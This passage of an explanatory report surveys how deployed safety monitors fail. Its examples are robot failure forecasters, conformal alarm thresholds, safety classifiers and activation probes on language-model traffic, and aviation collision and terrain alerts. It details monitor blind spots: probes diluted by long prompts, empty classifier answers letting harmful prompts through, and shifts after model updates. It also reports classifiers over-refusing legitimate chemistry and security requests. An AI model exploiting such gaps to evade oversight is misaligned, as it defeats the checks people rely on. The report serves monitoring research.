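- a manual check of when each failure began, because the software inferred this from rules such as "no progress for 25 steps"
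- a single definition of "shortly before a failure", since they used 20 steps to fit the monitor and 15 to test it
- a comparison with monitors that use only the camera images, to find out whether the internal activity adds anything
- a supervisor that responds to warnings, with a fallback that developers have shown to be safe

Even if the monitor succeeded on all of these in the simulator, it might still fail on a physical robot. The experiment also doesn't show whether the warnings came early enough, because a timeout can occur long after the point when the robot could still have recovered.

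### A monitor that learns from outcomes

Developers normally fit a monitor before deployment and then freeze it. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, propose one that keeps learning from whether each attempt succeeds. The monitor is a small network that reads the robot model's internal activity and produces a failure score. After each attempt, the software adjusts only the final layer of this network, by choosing weights θ that minimise

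$$\sum_{k \le e} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k} \sum_{c \in k} \left(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

Here *y_k* is 1 if attempt *k* failed and 0 if it succeeded, *n_k* is the number of moments in the attempt, and *e* is the latest attempt. The monitor's internal representation at moment *c* is *z_c*. The factor ρ, set to 0.999, slowly reduces the influence of old attempts. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, θ̄, until there are enough outcomes to justify a change. The published formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.

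In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues changed the lighting, objects, camera position and other conditions without signalling the changes to the monitor. The learning monitor ranked failures better than the frozen one in four of five test sets, raising the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, with no clear difference in the fifth.

They also replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot models on physical arms. After the robot switched to another task or version of its policy, the frozen monitor scored an average of 0.536, close to chance, and the learning monitor scored 0.656. The learning monitor was no better than the frozen one over the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Before any switch, the learning monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.62 for the frozen one.

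An operator usually knows when a robot has changed tasks and could refit the monitor then. A full refit at the switch scored 0.613, about 0.04 less than the 0.656 from continuous learning. Even with continuous learning, the monitor ranks a failed run above a successful one in only about two out of three pairs. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run the method on a live robot but plan to do so next.

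The method depends on accurate outcomes. When the researchers reversed 20% of them, the monitor ranked failures less well in all five simulated test sets and on the recorded runs. Hiding half the outcomes made little difference in simulation, but on the recorded runs it lowered the score by 0.060, about half of what the monitor had gained by learning. Air traffic would provide far fewer failures to learn from, because aircraft rarely lose separation and controllers intervene when they expect them to.

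### An alarm threshold from past errors

Even with better ranking, a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past errors and guarantees how often new errors will exceed it, provided that new cases resemble old ones in a specific sense.

Suppose a monitor forecasts the smallest distance between two aircraft, and engineers have 99 past cases in which they can compare the forecast with what happened. For each case, they calculate by how much the forecast overestimated the distance, and they sort these errors from smallest to largest. To let no more than 10% of new errors exceed the threshold, they use the 90th smallest. In general, for *n* past errors and a permitted share *a*, the threshold *q* is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest error, and

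$$P(\text{new error} \le q) \ge 1 - a$$

If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 nautical miles, the monitor subtracts 1.5 from each forecast and raises an alarm when the result is below the 5-mile minimum. It would raise an alarm for a pair forecast to pass 6 miles apart, but not 7.

The guarantee holds if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor forecast does not break the guarantee, because its larger past errors produce a more cautious threshold.

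Live use can break this assumption. If stronger winds made 30% of live errors larger than 1.5 miles, the threshold would fail three times as often as intended. Successive forecasts for the same pair of aircraft are not exchangeable either, because an error at one radar update usually persists at the next.

A permitted share of 10% is also far too high for air traffic. Reducing it to 0.1% would require at least 999 past errors from conditions like those in live use.

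### A threshold that adapts

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability. It changes *a* after each case:

$$a(t+1) = a(t) + g \cdot \bigl(a^* - \text{err}(t)\bigr)$$

The target share is *a\**, and err(*t*) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. The step size *g* sets how quickly the rule reacts. A smaller *a* raises the threshold on the error, so the monitor assumes the error may be larger and raises alarms sooner. The table shows five cases with a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05.

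| Case | *a*(*t*) | Threshold, as a percentile of past errors | Did the error exceed it? | *a*(*t* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | No | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5th | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th | Yes | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5th | No | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th | No | 0.025 |

Each error above the threshold lowers *a* by 0.045, and each error below it raises *a* by 0.005. Nine cases below the threshold therefore balance one above it, which pulls the long-run share towards 10%. After *T* cases, the share can differ from the target by at most

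$$\frac{\max\{a(1),\,1-a(1)\} + g}{T\,g}$$

Lin and colleagues used a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. If the adjustment starts at the target, the share can differ from the target by at most 181/*T* after *T* cases. At one case every six seconds, the share could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 cases (about 100 minutes) and about 12% after 10,000 (about 17 hours). A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the threshold jump more from case to case.

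The limit applies to the average and doesn't guarantee anything about the next case. Suppose that, with Lin and colleagues' settings and a fixed set of past errors, 900 forecasts in calm weather all have errors below the threshold. The rule raises *a* from 0.10 to 0.55, which makes the monitor much less cautious. If a storm then pushes the next 100 errors above the threshold, *a* returns to 0.10. Exactly 10% of the 1,000 errors exceeded the threshold, which meets the limit, but they include every case in the storm.

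The rule also requires the actual outcome, so err(*t*) is unknown whenever a controller turns an aircraft after an alarm. Engineers could update the rule using only the pairs that controllers left alone, but those would mostly be pairs that looked safe.

Jadhav and colleagues apply the same idea to the failure score, moving the alarm threshold only after successful attempts, because an alarm can be false only if the attempt succeeds. In simulation, this kept the false alarm rate at 8% to 9% overall, near the 10% target, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. On the simulated tasks used to design the method, also moving the threshold after failures cut the detection rate from 94% to 29%, because correct alarms made the monitor less sensitive.

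### Assuming a limit on the shift

In robust conformal prediction, engineers assume that the distribution of live errors differs from that of past errors by at most a stated amount, ε, and choose a more cautious threshold to allow for that difference. If this assumption is true, the guarantee applies to each new case and not just to the long-run average, which makes it slightly stronger than the adaptive guarantee. However, ε must be smaller than the permitted share of errors, and a larger ε requires more past data.

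Lin and colleagues compared the methods in two driving simulations. In one, a small car drove through corridors using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers removed some beams or added noise. In the other, a racing car had trained with one other vehicle on the track and was tested with up to five. The monitor predicted each car's path five steps ahead and raised an alarm if the car might come too close to a wall or another vehicle.

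They also tested the adaptive method together with incremental learning. The software saved cases where the prediction was badly wrong, trained additional predictors on them, and chose the predictor that best fitted the current situation. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the precision.

| Method | 5 of 21 lidar beams missing | Strongest lidar noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
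| Prediction with no margin | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45%, 87% | 63%, 87% | 77%, 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

The shift was too large for the robust method in every setting. Lin and colleagues had assumed a shift of at most 0.08 for the corridor and 0.03 for the track, but they estimated actual shifts of 0.14 to 0.45. Even test drives under training conditions exceeded the limits. The robust threshold covered only 36% to 52% of errors, when it should have covered 90%. With the same past data, it should also have been at least as cautious as an ordinary threshold, yet the ordinary one covered 64% to 92%. The way the researchers applied the method may therefore explain part of the result.

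The adaptive method met its long-run guarantee throughout, but with missing lidar beams it detected only 56% of the dangerous situations. A monitor can therefore meet its target for forecast errors and still miss the errors that matter. Incremental learning raised the detection rate to 94%, but about a quarter of the alarms were then false.

These additional predictors were trained partly on simulated crashes, and comparable data cannot be collected from live air traffic. The monitor also had the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. The lidar faults affected the driving policy but not the monitor, so the experiment did not test what happens when both receive the same bad data, as they could during a radar gap.

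### Recovering instead of only stopping

A monitor that detects danger is of limited use if the system can respond only by stopping. Lin and Lee object that monitors that make a system abstain can leave it doing nothing, which is especially harmful when no person can take over. In the landing experiment, the three monitors together rejected 41% of images even without added fog or noise. An aircraft on approach cannot wait for better images, so it would need another source of position or have to abandon the landing.

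One proposal is to pair monitoring with recovery. In an example, after software detects a shift, a reinforcement learning agent chooses a series of changes to the image, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make it look more like the training images. The original classifier then processes the changed image without retraining. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers affected by weather and image faults.

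Recovery can only use information that is still in the data. Removing noise may make a runway visible again, but it can't restore a clearance that never reached the system. The corrected input may also pass an out-of-distribution detector while the model's answer is still wrong, so the monitor would have to check the outcome as well as the corrected input.

When the air traffic agent abstains, it hands the decision back to a controller. This is safer than leaving a robot without instructions, but only if the controller has enough time and is still following the traffic closely. The alternative closest to Lin and Lee's proposal would be to correct the data first, for example by updating an aircraft's forecast speed from the radar track. The agent would then hand over the decision if the corrected forecast still showed a conflict it had not resolved.

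## Safety classifiers on language-model traffic

Companies that offer language models to the public use safety classifiers to catch requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Some of these classifiers already run on live traffic, meaning requests from users. A classifier scores each request or answer for harmful content. If the score exceeds a threshold that developers set using test data, the software blocks the exchange or sends it to a stricter check.

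Some classifiers process the text, and these may be small models trained for the task or large language models prompted to classify it. Others, called probes, use the internal activations of the model that is answering the user, as Mahato and Ren's monitor did for a robot. A probe needs little extra computation because the model computes those activations anyway.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind penalise false alarms heavily when setting thresholds, because harmful requests are rare. They minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

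### Probes trained on short requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Users can also submit whole code repositories, so the researchers tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

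| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring components | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

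Averaging fails because the surrounding code dilutes the harmful request. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 200-token harmful request. If each token in the request scores +4 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code. Using only the highest scores avoids dilution, but a harmless prompt of a million tokens has many chances to contain a few high scores, which may be why that probe flagged 82% of such prompts.

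The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages token scores over a sliding 10-token window and uses the highest average. Extra code outside a window can't dilute its average, and averaging reduces the influence of a single stray token. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Tests on short prompts would have given little warning that the attention probe would miss most attacks in long ones. On short prompts, the attention probe missed 10.0% of attacks and the selected probe missed 8.6%. On long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.9% and the selected probe missed 3.0%. The attention probe's false-alarm rate on long prompts was zero, which might have looked reassuring on its own.

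Language models used as classifiers can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of them, compared with 11.4% of short ones. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the model only for the 8% or so of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

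The new design fixed the problem with length, but some other shifts in traffic still caused errors. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short harmless questions about security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. Staff at a security company could therefore face far more false alarms than the average user.

These findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the percentages come from test sets. The researchers made the long prompts by having Gemini recall code repositories related to each request, and users may combine code and questions differently.

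### Detecting a change in the scores

Kramár and colleagues could test long prompts because they expected them. An unexpected shift is harder to notice, since nobody labels live requests as harmful or harmless when they arrive. One option is to watch for changes in the distribution of the classifier's scores.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a single-author preprint, tested a detector based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The test compares recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores. For any value *x*, let *F*_ref(*x*) be the share of reference scores at or below *x*, and *F*_recent(*x*) the same share for recent scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

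$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, and the recent scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. All five reference scores are at or below 0.10, but only two of the five recent scores are. The gap at *x* = 0.10 is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. No other value of *x* gives a larger gap, so *D* = 0.6.

A gap that size could easily arise by chance with five scores, so Leong used windows of 100 or 200. With each new request, the latest score replaces the oldest in the window and the software recalculates *D*. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams without a shift and recorded the highest *D* in each. The threshold was the 97th percentile of those values.

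The main experiment used two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two based on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- prompts from public collections of attempts to get around a model's safeguards
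- harmful prompts with added text designed to fool a classifier

The experiment had 800 runs, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The detector succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. In the other 106, it raised a false alarm before the shift, on the matching stream, or both. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream.

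With the smaller window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. The delay depended on both the type of shift and the classifier. Across both window sizes, the detector took an average of 28 prompts to detect paraphrases from DeBERTa's scores and 86 from ShieldGemma's. Leong therefore suggests tuning the detector separately for each classifier.

As Leong points out, the streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the 86.8% measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of classifier accuracy. A classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would trigger the alarm, but the KS test would detect no change if the classifier wrongly gave them the same low scores as harmless prompts.

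The test data also had flaws. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. In a manual check, 14% to 20% of the paraphrases were refusals by the model meant to write them. The revised preprint makes nineteen corrections, but the main detection figure hardly changed, from 86.6% to 86.8%.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct and compares this approach with ordinary drift monitors at the same false-alarm rate. Such estimates could help operators decide which score changes need attention, but the estimator would need testing on new traffic.

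### False alarms on mixed traffic

The reference prompts in Leong's main experiment came from one dataset, but people use a live service for many purposes. To imitate this variety, Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from general chat, programming, creative writing, longer conversations and the original dataset. With DeBERTa as the classifier, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this mixture. The detector was responding to ordinary variety missing from its reference data, not to a fault in the classifier.

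Recalibrating the alarm threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. But a threshold that tolerates more variety is probably higher, so the detector may take longer to flag a real change. The sample also has to stay representative. A threshold set during a quiet month could cause false alarms when students return to university and send more essays.

Creative writing was the main cause of the shift detector's false alarms, even though Leong had already removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. That filter removed 62% of the creative prompts, which DeBERTa would have wrongly flagged as unsafe. The detector's 23.4% false-alarm rate does not include these classifier errors.

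The mixture came from existing datasets, and only about 2% of it was code, compared with a planned 15%. Live traffic at a company whose users mostly write software would be quite different. The result supports recalibrating on an operator's own traffic, but the factor of 5.4 may not apply elsewhere.

A small change in traffic is harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS detector raised an alarm in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of requests came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 requests. CUSUM's reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

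### When the language model is updated

A probe can also fail when the traffic stays the same. Developers regularly replace a language model with a new version, and a probe fitted to the old model then receives activations from the new one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed across 16 updates of public language models.

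The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe detects 90% of harmful requests, that increase reduces the share of correct alarms from about 8% to 0.6%.

AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but harmless prompts cross the threshold. A developer who checked only AUROC after an update would see almost no change.

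The KS test, by contrast, raises too many alarms. When Shire and Kim used it to compare the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after updates, it raised an alarm in about 46% of the cases where the classifier's false-alarm rate had neither doubled nor halved. Estimating the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold from the mean and spread of the new scores worked better. This check flagged 92% of the damaging changes and cleared 90% of the others.

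Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. To check the detection rate, developers would also need harmful prompts. Monitors that read an air traffic agent's internal values would need similar checks whenever engineers retrained the agent.

### A monitor that returns no score

A language model acting as a safety classifier may fail to return a score. Reasoning models reason in hidden text before they reply, and that text counts towards their output token limit. If the limit is too low, the model reaches it before giving a score. The software then receives an empty answer and may replace it with a default score.

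Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini returned scores for all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 99. All three models' scores at this limit perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts.

Leong discovered the problem by accident. The study's software read an empty answer as 1, the highest risk, so in an early screening 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong first suspected that their safety training had made them overcautious. Software that read an empty answer as 0 would have let every harmful prompt through without an error message.

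The failure can also affect harmful prompts much more than harmless ones. Leong measured how often o3 returned a valid score at different limits and fitted a curve to each group:

$$P(\text{valid score}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(T - T_{50})}}$$

Here *T* is the token limit, *T*₅₀ is the limit at which half the answers are valid, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. For simple harmless prompts, *T*₅₀ was 46 and *k* was 0.173. For harmful prompts with added text, *T*₅₀ was 117 and *k* was 0.047. At a limit of 60 tokens, the curves give valid answers for about 92% of the harmless prompts and 6% of the harmful ones.

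If an operator chose that limit after testing it on everyday requests, the overall share of valid answers would stay near 92% while the monitor failed on most harmful requests, because those are rare. The harmful prompts were also longer and more complicated than the harmless ones, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

A KS test on the scores could miss this too, because if the software records empty answers as 0, they resemble the low scores of harmless traffic. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure of the monitor. Operators could then track the share of missing scores separately and send the affected requests to another check. Raising the token limit may not be enough. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts.

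### Reports from live use

Few published studies compare a monitor's test results with its live results, and most of those comparisons are incomplete. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) provides one of the clearest, for a monitor that checks the output of a language-model agent. One of the monitor's rules treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. In offline tests, the monitor caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four fault-free outputs.

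On the monitor's first live run, in shadow mode, the rule flagged a legitimate star-rating field as fabricated text. About ten sources used the same field, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms during the next 26 days.

Four sound outputs were far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 53%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in four independent cases. The 26 quiet days are better evidence that the fix worked, but they cannot show whether the monitor would have caught a real fault in live use.

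A low average false-alarm rate can hide high rates for particular users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers refused little user traffic, but they wrongly flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark of specialist questions. The rate was 1.5% for chemistry questions from MMLU, a much easier general knowledge benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), suggests that training data more representative of live traffic could improve the classifiers further.

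OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns of a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the company's monitors may affect legitimate work while it calibrates its classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, the system may reroute suspicious-looking requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. The company expects this to affect a very small share of traffic, but that could still include a large share of the requests from security professionals.

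*SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk model in commercial use and reports that the model's gains lasted for several months in two live applications. The developers withheld the traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. They present the deployment as evidence that the system works, not as a measurement of how well it works.

False alarms are easier to measure in live use than missed cases, because reviewers can examine the requests a classifier flagged. To find what it missed, they have to search the requests it let through. If one in 10,000 of those were harmful, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen requests to find 30.

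## Collision and terrain alerts in aviation

Investigators reconstruct crashes and near collisions from flight recorders and radar data, so failures of aviation alerts are harder to overlook than a safety classifier's missed harmful requests, which usually go unnoticed. Collision alerts for pilots and terrain alerts for both pilots and controllers have all failed in ways that validation did not prevent. These alerts follow rules that engineers fixed in advance, so machine learning did not cause the failures.

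### How TCAS II works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is a last defence against mid-air collisions. According to Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025), it works independently of air traffic control and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment. Its onboard unit tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder replies. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS II, their units coordinate by data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

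The basic measure of danger is the time left until the aircraft are closest:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance between the aircraft}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds before they meet. At a closing speed of 90 knots, they would have 400 seconds. An alarm based on distance alone would treat the two cases the same way.

Manufacturers built several collision avoidance prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They worked properly in staged encounters but would have raised too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace near airports. Staged encounters consist almost entirely of hazards, so they provide little evidence about false alarms.

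Developers later installed TCAS II prototypes on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service, with the displays visible to trained observers but not to the pilots. Like a shadow trial, this setup could show how often alarms occurred in real traffic, but not how pilots would respond to them.

### Simulated encounters and the standard pilot

Real near collisions are too rare to provide enough test cases, so engineers simulate them. They start from recorded radar tracks, or from a statistical model of such tracks called an encounter model, and generate many pairs of aircraft on dangerous courses. They then run the same encounters with and without TCAS to see how much of the collision risk it removes.

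Chludzinski (1999), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, evaluated version 7 of TCAS II on about two million simulated encounters derived from US tracks. A main goal was to study its new reversal logic, which can change a climb advisory to a descent, or a descent to a climb, during an encounter.

A simulation also needs a rule for what the pilots do. The standard pilot response specifies how long they wait and how hard the aircraft then accelerates up or down. The usual values for a first advisory are 5 seconds and 0.25 *g*, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If the advisory comes *T* seconds before the closest point, the aircraft's change in altitude by then is

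$$h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

where *v* is the required vertical speed, *d* the delay and *a* the acceleration. With *v* at 1,500 feet per minute and *T* at 25 seconds, *h* is about 460 feet.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and TCAS advises the first crew to climb and the second to descend. The first crew gives the standard response. The table shows how the vertical separation between the aircraft at their closest point depends on the second crew's response.

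| What the second crew does | Vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Gives the standard response | about 920 feet |
| Starts to descend 5 seconds later than that | about 800 feet |
| Stays level | about 460 feet |
| Climbs instead | 0 feet |
| Climbs instead, but TCAS reverses the first crew's advisory after 10 seconds | about 510 feet |

The last row assumes that the first crew reacts to the reversal within 2.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.35 *g*. In this example, a late response reduces separation by about 120 feet, and a response in the wrong direction removes all of it unless TCAS detects the error and reverses the other aircraft's advisory.

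### How pilots responded in service

Europe made TCAS II version 7.0 mandatory in 2000. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists three safety issues that emerged with version 7.0. Some pilots responded in the wrong direction to the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Others received the same advisory and flew through the altitude a controller had cleared them to. The logic for reversing an advisory was also flawed.

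The wrong-way responses came from unclear wording. The advisory required a lower vertical speed, so a crew climbing at 2,500 feet per minute might have had to slow to 1,000, but the spoken alert did not specify whether to speed up or slow down. A later Eurocontrol study describes the responses as unintentional. A simulated pilot who always interprets the advisory correctly cannot make this mistake, so more simulated encounters with the standard response would not have revealed it.

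The reversal flaw mattered when one aircraft moved against its advisory, for example because a controller had given the crew a conflicting instruction. The two aircraft could then climb or descend together, which engineers call a vertical chase. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse the complying crew's advisory, which left the aircraft in the situation shown in the fourth row of the table.

Eurocontrol's *SIR Final Report* (2004) traces a proposed correction to the TCAS reversal logic back to 2000, the year version 7.0 became mandatory. In July 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany. The airliner's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb, and the cargo crew was following its own TCAS advisory to descend.

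A worked example from Eurocontrol shows that version 7.1 can detect that the other aircraft is not complying and issue a reversal. Version 7.1 also replaces "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", which means reducing the vertical speed to zero. The new wording makes the required action clearer and keeps a climbing aircraft from continuing slowly through its cleared altitude.

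Lincoln Laboratory tested the new version on more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot ignored the advisory. The researchers also checked whether the new reversal logic made encounters worse when both pilots complied. This test was necessary because an unneeded reversal could turn an aircraft back towards the other one.

The corrections took much longer to reach aircraft than to design. European Union rules (2025) applied to new aircraft from March 2012 and to older ones from December 2015, about 15 years after the first proposal to change the reversal logic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected older versions to stay in use for the foreseeable future where it had authorised them.

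### Tuning ACAS X against a model

TCAS II's designers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, designers used a computer to derive the best advisory from a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. Katz and colleagues (2025) include both systems in a review of designs that regulators have accepted.

The calculation assigns a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to alerts, reversals and other disruptions. For each situation *s*, it finds the advisory *a* with the lowest expected total cost:

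$$J(s) = \min_a \left[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

*C* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next. The calculation works backwards from the closest point and stores the results in a table, which the onboard equipment reads in flight.

Engineers then run the table through simulated encounters. If it raises too many alarms or allows too many near collisions, they adjust the penalties and recalculate the table. This lets them treat pilots' responses as uncertain, so an advisory can account for a crew that may react late or not at all.

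The result still depends on the encounter and pilot models. If they leave out a common mistake, the optimisation does not protect against it, and a test with the same models will not reveal the gap. The air traffic control agent's value estimate has the same weakness. Testing ACAS X on separately recorded encounters and different pilot models makes such a gap less likely, but only operational records can show which mistakes pilots make in practice.

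The UN's civil aviation agency added ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, to its standards in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). In March 2025, European authorities approved it for use, so problems in service there have had far less time to emerge than with TCAS II.

### The terrain warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its night approach to Guam and hit a hill about 3 miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*, in 2000.

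The FAA had a ground-based system for preventing such accidents, called the minimum safe altitude warning. Its software compares each aircraft's reported altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the aircraft's position and predicts whether the aircraft will soon be too low. If an aircraft is too low or is predicted to be, a visual and an audible alarm alert a controller, who can then warn the crew.

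When the FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990, it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. It produced many nuisance alarms, so in March 1993 staff prepared new settings that switched off alerts within 54 nautical miles. After these took effect in February 1995, the system covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, about 3.6% of its original area, and the airport was well within the area where alerts were off.

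Staff had intended the change to be temporary, until they found a better way to reduce the nuisance alarms. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) notes that nobody had documented the agreement to make it. When the FAA installed new software in April 1996, it carried over the same settings.

After the crash, the FAA simulated the approach with the original coverage and found that the alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. A different system with simpler rules generated a visual warning for controllers, but only about 6 seconds before impact.

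An earlier alarm would have helped only if the radar controller had noticed it and called the tower controller, who would then have had to warn the crew. The radar controller had already told the crew to contact the airport tower and could no longer speak to them directly. He said he had stopped monitoring the flight because he had other duties. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for them to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill.

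The NTSB concluded that the accident happened mainly because the captain briefed and executed the approach poorly and the other crew members failed to monitor him. It listed the inhibited warning system and the FAA's inadequate management of it as contributing factors.

### How the inhibition escaped notice

The warning logic worked as designed in the simulation, but the configuration had changed since the original installation. Testing the standard software elsewhere could not have revealed settings specific to Guam.

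The FAA had several chances to discover the problem. After a 1989 incident in Kansas City, where an airliner struck power cables inside an area without alerts, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. In October 1993, seven months after staff had prepared the new settings for Guam, the FAA replied that it had issued guidance to do so.

In July 1995, an FAA evaluation recorded that Guam's warning system was inhibited, but listed this as information that required no action. FAA records show that the system was also reviewed that month as part of a national check of warning settings. Another evaluation in April 1997 did not mention the inhibition.

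The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, about two and a half years after the inhibition took effect. Engineers adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, but controllers still received about 18 a day, or 6,600 a year. If one real hazard arose each year, only about one alarm in 6,600 would be correct. The nuisance alarms were a real problem, but switching off nearly all the coverage also removed the alarm needed before the crash.

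Further checks found faults at other sites. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, staff had not adapted the settings to a new radar. A test flight at Florence, South Carolina, found an area where alerts were inhibited without the FAA's knowledge. At two other facilities, staff had entered heights above the ground where the software required heights above sea level, which set the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low.

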